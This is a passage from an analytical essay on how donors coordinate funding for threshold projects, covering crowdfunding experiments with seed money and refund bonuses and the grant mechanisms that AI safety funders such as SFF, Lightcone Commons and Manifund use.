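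Groups also tended to stay with the first project they funded. Across all four versions, 49 of the 60 groups funded the same project every time they succeeded, two switched, and nine never funded anything.

### Seed money and early gifts

Seed money leaves less to raise, and it may also show other donors that somebody takes the project seriously. Fundraising experts have recommended starting with 20% to 40% of the target. *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) describes a field experiment, published in 2002, in which more seed money for a university's fundraising campaign increased both the number of donors and the size of their gifts. But a campaign can raise more for one cause partly by drawing gifts away from others, and the Dutch experiment shows how this might happen.

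Ansink and colleagues seeded one project with 20 free tokens and raised its target by 20, so participants still had to supply the same amount. With two projects, seeding the weaker one had no statistically significant effect on its contributions or its chance of success. With six projects, the researchers seeded one that cost more and paid less than one of the original two, and that no group had funded without the seed. It then received significantly more money and sometimes reached its target. Groups still funded about 0.9 projects on average, as they had without the seed, so the seed only affected which project they funded.

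Andreoni's argument for seed money depends on reducing the remaining gap, which the Dutch design deliberately ruled out, so these results don't count against it. The experiment tested whether seed money attracts attention, which appears to matter mainly when donors face a long list of projects. An early gift can also do harm by drawing attention to a worse project. In all 11 cases across the experiment where a clearly inferior project reached its target, someone had given it a large contribution near the start, averaging 13 of their 34 tokens.

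Ansink and colleagues also tried to draw attention to one of the two original projects by adding a decoy, a slightly worse version of that project. Marketing research suggests that a decoy makes the better option more attractive, but contributions to the better project fell sharply, and some groups funded the decoy.

A second experiment repeated three of the five versions with 270 people and real conservation projects run by Natuurmonumenten, a Dutch nature charity. Successful projects now paid money to the charity instead of to the participants. The decoy did similar harm, and seeding one of two projects again had no significant effect. Contributions were 17% lower than in the first experiment, but 58% fewer projects reached their targets. When a group is only just reaching its targets, a small drop in giving can greatly reduce the number it reaches.

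Evidence from crowdfunding sites also suggests that early gifts matter, but it is harder to interpret. Cason and colleagues cite a finding that a project's chance of success doubles with each tenfold increase in the number of Facebook friends its founder has, and other studies that attribute such advantages to friends giving early. But founders with many friends may also have better projects or be better at promoting them. Failure is common. In August 2013, about 56% of projects on Kickstarter, which collects pledges only if a project reaches its target, were failing, according to figures that Corazzini and colleagues cite.

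The importance of early pledges is a little puzzling when donors can get their money back. A pledge reduces the amount left to raise, but it also reduces how much more the donor is willing to add. Cason and colleagues prove that, if donors respond only to the amounts pledged and the time left, these effects cancel out and the timing of pledges makes no difference to the chance of success. They conclude that early pledges signal whether others intend to cooperate.

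In a laboratory experiment with two-minute campaigns and a target of 300, the campaigns that succeeded without any special incentive had raised 209 on average by the halfway point, compared with 129 for those that failed. Participants who saw little early giving were less likely to give later. A foundation that waits for others to commit may therefore discourage them, even if it intends to pay.

### Paying donors when a campaign fails

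An assurance contract makes it safe to pledge, but donors who expect the campaign to fail still have no reason to do so. In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a "dominant assurance contract", under which the organizer also pays a bonus to everyone who pledged if the campaign fails.

Suppose a project costs $300 and needs $100 from each of three donors, who each value it at $150. The table shows how much one donor gains or loses.

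| What the other two do | Pledges, with refund only | Pledges, with refund and $10 bonus | Doesn't pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pledge | $50 | $50 | $0 |
| One or neither pledges | $0 | $10 | $0 |

With the bonus, each donor does better by pledging whatever the others do, which makes pledging a dominant strategy. All three donors pledge, so the project goes ahead and the organizer never pays the bonus.

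This works because the project needs all three donors. If there were a fourth donor and the other three had already pledged, the fourth would gain $150 by staying out and only $50 by pledging. The bonus would still prevent the outcome in which nobody pledges, but it wouldn't prevent free-riding.

Bonuses are also risky for the organizer of a bad project. If each of the three donors values the project at only $80, their combined value of $240 is less than its cost. Two donors might still pledge in the hope of collecting the bonus. The third would stay out, because pledging would complete the project and cost them $20 more than it was worth to them. The campaign would then fail, and the organizer would have to pay $20 in bonuses.

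Later versions make the bonus a percentage of each pledge. Cason and Zubrickas tested one in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (2017). In theory, as long as the total bonus doesn't exceed the project's net value, the project always gets funded and nobody collects a bonus. In the laboratory, people responded to the bonuses broadly as predicted, but they deviated systematically in ways economists expect when people sometimes make mistakes.

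The larger experiment by Cason and colleagues tested whether it matters when donors can earn the bonus. The participants were 280 students at Purdue University, who earned an average of $26.25 each. In groups of ten, they had two minutes to pledge to either or both of two projects, each needing 300 experimental dollars, or $6 in real money. Each project was worth a random amount between 20 and 100 to each student. Students could see pledges as they came in, but not one another's values.

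| Bonus if the campaign fails | Campaigns funded | Average shortfall in failed campaigns | Average bonus paid per campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 of 170 (44%) | 86 | 0 |
| 20% of all pledges | 133 of 220 (60%) | 29 | 21 |
| 20% of pledges in the first minute | 154 of 230 (67%) | 50 | 13 |

Both kinds of bonus increased success significantly. The difference between their success rates, 60% and 67%, was not significant, but the early bonus was clearly cheaper. When students could earn the bonus at any time, they tended to wait. The typical campaign was not close enough for one person to complete until 10 seconds before the deadline, which left little time to sort out who would pay. With the early bonus, the typical campaign reached that point about halfway through. A smaller early bonus of 10%, tested with only four groups, produced a success rate of 49%.

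The comparison may somewhat overstate the bonuses' effect. Projects without a bonus always ran beside a project that offered one, and students were more likely to make their first pledge to a project with an early bonus than to one without. Some of the difference in success could therefore be money that moved from one project to the other. The researchers controlled for the rival project's value and bonus and found that these generally had no significant effect, but a test in which no project offered a bonus would have been more convincing.

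Early bonuses roughly covered their own cost in the experiment. If each project cost 273 and raised 300, the organizer would have made an average surplus of about 16 with the early bonus, 15 with no bonus, and 3 with bonuses on all pledges. But a charity that runs only one campaign can't count on getting the average result. In the early-bonus version, a failed campaign cost the organizer about 13% of its target. For the three-funder project, that would be nearly $400,000, which the charity would owe just after failing to raise its budget.

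Foundations also have less reason than students to care about the bonus. If A and the organizer would spend an extra $100,000 equally well, moving it from one to the other achieves nothing A values, so A is as indifferent as it was with an ordinary refund. Refund bonuses seem better suited to crowdfunding, or to a campaign where a wealthy outsider provides the bonus, than to a few grantmakers with the same goals.

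Every project in the 2021 experiment was worth more than it cost, so the results don't show whether bonuses would also help bad projects. In *Signaling Quality*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2025) study donors and investors who can't tell good projects from bad ones. An organizer with a strong project is more willing to offer a bonus because they are less likely to have to pay it, so the offer is a sign of quality. Consistent with this, investors in their laboratory experiment were significantly more likely to invest in a project when its organizer had chosen to offer a bonus, as Tabarrok explains in Marginal Revolution's *Signaling Quality in Crowdfunding Projects with Refund Bonuses* (2024).

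For charities, though, the offer mostly signals that the organizer expects to reach the target. An organizer who knew that A, B and C were all overrating the 12-unit project could offer a large bonus with little risk.

### How foundations differ from the participants

The biggest difference between foundations and the participants in these experiments is that foundations can talk to each other. Participants could communicate only through their contributions, and groups facing four identical projects needed several rounds to settle on one, which three program officers could do in a phone call. The high failure rates with many similar projects are therefore weak evidence about funders who share values and speak regularly, but funders who each publish a list of favorites and don't coordinate further could fail in the same way.

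The groups of four to ten people were closer in size to a set of foundations than to the crowd behind a Kickstarter project. But Cason and colleagues cite research in which groups of 10 could find it as hard as groups of 40 or 100 to fund a shared good efficiently.

Students had two financial incentives that program officers lack. They earned money when a project succeeded, and they kept whatever they didn't contribute. The conservation experiment removed only the first incentive, so it probably understates how well foundations would do, since their unspent money goes to other grants. Funders who also value those other grants are less tempted to hold back than students are, and the bigger risk is that they sincerely disagree about which project is best. The 2024 experiment is the most relevant to that risk because differences of opinion alone produced its lowest success rate.

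The members of most groups dealt with one another repeatedly, as foundations do. Students got better at choosing the same project, but in the two-minute campaigns they also learned to wait, and success rates fell over time. Funders who meet every year could easily pick up both habits. An early deadline for commitments would help reduce the waiting, and unlike a refund bonus, it costs nothing if the campaign fails.

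## How AI safety funders combine their decisions

Some AI safety funders do more than talk to one another. They use software to combine their decisions and divide the bills.

AI safety funding is concentrated among a few funders. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on November 1, lists 13 funders that together expected to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for $1 billion of this, or 54%. The OpenAI Foundation ($250 million) and the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy ($200 million) bring the top three's share to 78%. In 2025, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of a total of roughly $566 million. Many of these figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give through one another.

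Several funders on the list also share the same backers. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main backers, pays into two shared grant rounds alongside Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both men's wealth depends heavily on AI, so a crash could shrink several budgets at once. For a threshold project, funders failing together is in one way better than funders failing separately. When A, B and C were each 75% likely to pay, independently of one another, all three paid only 42% of the time. If they can only fail together, all three pay 75% of the time, and nobody pays alone. But when they do fail, no funder still has the money to step in.

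### How the S-process allocates money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grant rounds for Tallinn and sometimes for other funders. It uses a procedure called the S-process, which has three steps:

1. Evaluators, whom SFF calls Recommenders, read the applications. For each project, they draw a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do.
2. Each funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much it values letting each of them direct a further dollar.
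3. The evaluators take turns. On each turn, the software gives a little of an evaluator's money to whichever project that evaluator's curves now rate highest, and it continues until the money runs out.

Suppose two evaluators each direct $300,000, in increments of $100,000. Both like project X, but only the first sees any value in Y, and only the second sees any in Z.

| Project | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 | Third $100,000 |
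|---|---|---|---|
| X, to either evaluator | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Y, to the first evaluator | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Z, to the second evaluator | 9 | 5 | 1 |

If the first evaluator starts, each project ends up with $200,000, and each evaluator pays half of X's funding. The first evaluator gets 31 units of value and the second gets 30, each measured by its own curve.

The first evaluator could do slightly better by pretending that X was worthless. The second would then pay for all of X and have only $100,000 left for Z, while the first put all $300,000 into Y. The first evaluator would get 32 units and the second only 25. Mowshowitz, who has taken part in four SFF rounds, concedes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that people can game the system a little, but thinks they can't do so without making it obvious. That seems plausible when evaluators have to write notes and debate each other's choices,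 since somebody who praised X last year and now gives it zero will have to explain why.

Threshold projects are a worse fit, because software that ranks projects by the value of their next dollar never starts funding them. Evaluators could instead draw the curve for the 18-unit project, which needs the full $3 million, at its average value of 6 units per million. But suppose the group has $3 million in total and another project can turn $1 million into 7 units. The software funds that project first and leaves the 18-unit project $1 million short, so the group gets 7 units instead of 18. Somebody has to notice this and change the curves before the money is sent.

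### SFF's 2026 round

In its 2026 Main Round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants, nearly twice the 2025 amount. Tallinn funds $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million. Manifund calls this the first SFF round with more than one funder, but SFF described Tallinn as the "largest Funder" in a 2023 round, which implies there were others.

Under the turn-taking rule, each man's money should tend to go to the projects that his preferred evaluators rated highly. But the two totals don't show who paid for which grants, so from the totals alone one can credit Moskovitz with 46% of the round but not with a definite share of any project.

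It is easier to see which evaluators were behind a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) sorts them into three tracks. In its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), each organization's total is the sum of what the three tracks recommended, plus an amount from a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", apparently an average of the evaluators' views. The 2026 round had the same four parts. SFF had planned for the Main Track to be the largest, at $10–20 million, and it came to $13.49 million. The Freedom Track, estimated at $2–4 million, came to $31.22 million.

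Surprises like this matter to other donors, who need to guess what the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) will fund. SFF publishes an estimate before each round, but its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* show that every round from late 2022 through 2024 paid out more than the estimate, or more than the top of the range. In 2026 the estimate was $14–28 million. A donor who believed it and rescued a project that seemed likely to miss out may only have replaced money that Tallinn or Moskovitz would have given.

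Information that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes after a round is more useful. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommends grants beyond the level Tallinn funded. Tallinn has made his choices by then, so other donors have less reason to fear that their grants will displace his.

In the 2026 round, Mowshowitz had to deal with more than 200 applications, even after an initial filter, in a job that is supposed to take 30 hours, and thought the process "was clearly breaking down". Applications closed on April 22, but SFF didn't publish its recommendations until September 30. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the rounds, admitted that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from evaluators, and said it had not gone ahead with some of the grants they recommended.

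Some of the confusion was about a panel of nine outside organizations that SFC had asked for opinions on 30–35 disputed grants. The panel could only advise, but SFC's earlier messages had wrongly said it could approve or veto grants.

SFF's recommendations changed even after publication. Within about two weeks, the recommended total had dropped by about $1.4 million. SFF also publicly withdrew its recommendation for one recipient over public statements it found objectionable. Applicants bear most of this risk, since a recommendation isn't a promise and an organization that hires people because of one may not have the money to pay them. A co-funder who pays because SFF has announced a grant shares the risk.

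### Paying early and getting the money back

Projects that can't wait for a round can ask for a Speculation Grant. About 40 people can approve these grants, each from a budget of roughly $400,000–500,000. If the same organization is recommended for money in the next round, SFF subtracts what the organization has already received. For example, an organization that got $20,000 early and is then recommended for an ordinary grant of $35,000 receives another $15,000.

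Sometimes the round recommends less for an organization than it has already received. In 2024, Speculation Grants exceeded the round's recommendations by $0.85 million, out of the $19.86 million that SFF expected to distribute. The gap between money recommended and money distributed was about $0.59 million in 2025 and $0.51 million in 2026. If those gaps had the same cause, the early grantors mostly choose projects that the later evaluators also like, or are at least willing to reimburse.

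Reimbursement removes much of the penalty for going first, but only if evaluators judge the project as though nobody had paid yet. The next $20,000 would make no difference to the organization, because SFF will deduct it. An evaluator who withheld the money for that reason would leave the early grantor out of pocket, and fewer people would go first next time.

### Matching pledges and the leverage multiplier

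Since 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has made some of its recommendations as matching pledges. SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* explains that applicants choose the matching rate, the amount of outside money they hope to raise, a deadline, and how much they want as an ordinary grant before any matching. In its example, the Beta Institute asks for an ordinary grant of $35,000 and then a two-for-one match on up to $50,000 of donations. If the round recommends $100,000, the institute gets $35,000 outright and a pledge of $65,000, and it has to raise $32,500 to collect the whole pledge.

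This differs from an assurance contract because it has no target. If the institute raises only $20,000, it keeps that and collects $40,000 from SFF's funders. The main restriction is that SFF won't pay out less than $10,000 in matching money per quarter. The institute bears the risk of falling short, because the funders keep any matching money it doesn't claim. The funders' pledge isn't legally binding.

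In return, applicants who ask for a match get extra weight in the round. SFF outlines the calculation as follows:

1. Work out how much each organization would receive if there were no matching.
2. Use the evaluators' curves to find the value of that money.
3. Find the expected value again, this time including the outside money that the match should bring in.
4. Divide the result of step 3 by the result of step 2. This is the "leverage multiplier".
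5. Multiply every evaluator's curve for the organization by its multiplier.
6. Allocate the money again using the new curves.

Suppose an organization's first $100,000 is worth 10 units and its second is worth 6. If SFF's funders pledge $100,000 and outside donors match all of it, the organization gets $200,000, worth 16 units, and the multiplier is 1.6. An unmatched organization whose first $100,000 is worth 12 units would have ranked higher before the match, but it now ranks lower because the multiplier raises the matched organization's 10 units to 16.

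The software also accounts for organizations that probably won't claim the full amount. If this organization could raise only $50,000, the funders would add $50,000, and the total would be worth 10 units. The multiplier would then be 1, though the funders would have $50,000 left to spend on something else.

The multiplier can overstate what SFF's pledge adds because an outside gift can qualify even if the donor planned or promised it before SFF announced the match, as long as the money arrives afterward. The donor doesn't need to know about the match. Suppose someone had already promised the organization $100,000. SFF's money is then the second $100,000, which adds 6 units whether or not SFF calls it a match. The multiplier counts it as adding 16, which credits SFF's pledge with a gift it did not cause.

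Even when a match attracts a gift, the multiplier should exclude any good the donor would otherwise have done with the money. If that is 5 units, the pledge adds 11 units, not 16, and the multiplier should be 1.1. GiveWell made this correction in its pills example, but SFF's outline doesn't include it.

Matching can also lead to double counting. SFF describes outside gifts as funding "attributable to the Matching Pledge", while charities tell donors that their gifts bring in SFF's money. AI Safety Camp, a remote research program, told donors that SFF would match every dollar until the end of March 2026, with up to $50,000 still available. It also asked them for receipts and for permission to let SFF contact them, so that SFF could check that their gifts were eligible. SFF could easily also ask donors whether the match had changed how much they gave, and use the answers to correct the multiplier.

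One rule limits the circularity by disqualifying gifts that come directly or indirectly from a funder of the round. Since Moskovitz is now a funder, this seems to exclude grants from Coefficient Giving.

### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026 Lightcone Infrastructure, which had helped develop the S-process software, launched its own platform, Lightcone Commons, which is open to many funders. The platform's site describes a version of the giver's dilemma in which "everyone wants to be last".

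Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026), the launch post by Lightcone's chief executive, describes the platform's remedy. Funders list the projects they want to support in order of priority, or list evaluators whose choices they want to follow. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away in that round. If one is giving away $10 million and the other $5 million, and both want the project to receive $100,000, they pay about $67,000 and $33,000. If the second funder is willing to bring the project's total to $150,000, it pays the last $50,000 alone.

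A funder gains little by waiting under this rule, since its share doesn't depend on when it joined, but it can gain by bringing less money. Suppose two funders have $10 million each and both want a $3 million project. If both bring all their money, each pays $1.5 million. If one brings only $5 million and privately spends the rest on projects it prefers, it pays $1 million and its partner pays $2 million. Holding money back is harder to spot than a dishonest ranking because the other $5 million never appears on the platform.

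Funders can read all the applications and nearly all the evaluations before they commit any money, and can simulate how much each would pay. Whenever one funder changes its budget or its list, the others can respond, and the round ends only when all of them have approved their final grants. This comes close to the joint decision that A, B and C needed. In such a round, they could see that the 12-unit project was about to absorb all their money and remove it from their lists.

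Funders have two months to pay after locking in their choices. Lightcone will bar any funder that doesn't pay from all future rounds and will try to find a replacement. Applicants therefore bear the whole risk of a shortfall until the lock-in and much less risk afterward. Applicants can't count on the same funders in the next round, though. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, put about $2 million into the first round because it was closing down.

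Tallinn offered the first round $10 million on condition that other funders gave $10 million too. Habryka's tentative list had about $5 million from Moskovitz, at least $3 million and $2 million from two anonymous donors, and about $2 million each from the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. Two individuals planned to give about $300,000 between them. Using the lowest figures, the total was $14.3 million. Only Moskovitz's gift was individually necessary to meet Tallinn's condition, because without it the total would have been $9.3 million.

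Judged by counterfactual impact, Moskovitz could claim credit for the whole $10 million and the others for none of it. Shapley's rule, applied to everyone except Tallinn, would credit Moskovitz with half, the $3 million donor with a quarter, and the three $2 million donors with a twelfth each. The two individuals would get nothing, because their gifts wouldn't tip the total over $10 million whatever order the gifts were counted in. These results are fragile. If either anonymous donor had given $700,000 more, Moskovitz's gift would not have been necessary. And if Tallinn would otherwise have given the $10 million through SFF, the condition affected which projects got the money more than how much the field received.

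The other funders almost certainly met the condition. Manifund reports that Lightcone Commons expected its first round to grant about $45 million and named Tallinn among the funders, so the others must have given at least $10 million unless Tallinn gave more than $35 million. Recommendations were due around October 23. Lightcone had published no results by November 1, but has since announced that the grants are decided and released a report on the round. One recipient, Manifold Markets, said the funders had collectively granted it $275,000.

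Tallinn has attached a softer condition to a prize for safety inspections between AI companies. He will give at least $5 million, and up to $5 million more at a rate of $1 for every $2 from other funders. If others gave $9 million, he would add $4.5 million on top of his first $5 million, whereas the same $9 million would have released none of his money for Lightcone Commons. Donors have an extra reason to give under the all-or-nothing condition only if their gifts might be pivotal.

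Like SFF, Lightcone Commons has a way to pay urgent projects. Funders can give chosen people a budget for immediate grants, called direct grants. If one of these people gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 the next round allocates to it goes back into that person's budget. If the round allocates only $6,000, the budget loses $4,000 and the project gets nothing more. Habryka encourages funders to refund part of the cost of grants that narrowly missed out.

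Habryka dropped the leverage multiplier. Applicants can still mention a match, but evaluators judge for themselves whether it makes a grant more cost-effective. One commenter approved because "lots of the matching isn't really counterfactual". Evaluators also don't have to look at every application, which should help with the overload that Mowshowitz described. Funders normally pay 5% on top of their grants for these services, or up to $2.25 million on a $45 million round, though Lightcone charges large funders less.

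The software must have the exact amount each funder owes for each project, so it would be simple to divide credit for the money in proportion. Outsiders may not be able to do this. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, funders decide whether to publish their grants, and evaluators decide whether to publish their rankings.

### Pooled funds and public appeals

The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project doesn't need to divide the cost of each grant among its backers because they pay into a common fund. They include companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and grantmakers that also fund projects separately, such as Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. If a pool like this raises less than planned, it can support fewer projects instead of leaving many of them two-thirds funded. The lowest-ranked applicants then receive no grant. Pooling also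 means that backers give up some control over where their money goes.

When backers pool their money, the natural way to divide the credit is in proportion to what each gave. OpenAI supplied about 21% of the money, so it gets credit for roughly £210,000 of a £1 million grant. Manifund found no published figure for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, so outsiders can't calculate every backer's share. OpenAI's proportional share may overstate the difference it made, because without its money the project would presumably have dropped the fifth of its grants that looked weakest, and those may be worth much less than a fifth of the total.

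On Manifund's own platform, by contrast, donors choose projects one at a time. They gave $7.05 million to about 167 projects in the first ten months of 2026, an average of around $42,000 each. Applicants set a minimum, and donors' offers go through only if the total reaches it, so each appeal works as an assurance contract. Donors risk little, but an applicant whose offers fall short of the minimum gets nothing.

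The minimum is hard to choose. AI Safety Camp asked on Manifund for up to $126,000 for the basic costs of its next program, and up to $180,000 to let it plan further ahead. If it had set a minimum of $126,000 and attracted $120,000, it would have received nothing, though it could probably have run a smaller program. A low minimum would let it keep whatever it raised, but would no longer protect donors from paying for half a program. Everything on the platform is public, so a late donor can see how much is missing and who has already given. This makes it easy to divide credit in proportion to gifts, but it also tempts donors to wait, as students did in the two-minute campaigns.

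An organization can apply to SFF, Lightcone Commons and Manifund in the same year, but each platform coordinates only the funders who use it. In 2023, SFF ran a round at the same time as Lightspeed Grants, another program that Tallinn supported. SFF's announcement avoided double counting by treating any overlap in recommendations as Lightspeed's alone. In 2026, SFF announced its grants about three weeks before Lightcone Commons was due to announce its own. Lightcone's funders could therefore treat SFF's recommendations as nearly settled and fill the remaining gaps, while SFF's evaluators had to guess what Lightcone's funders would do.
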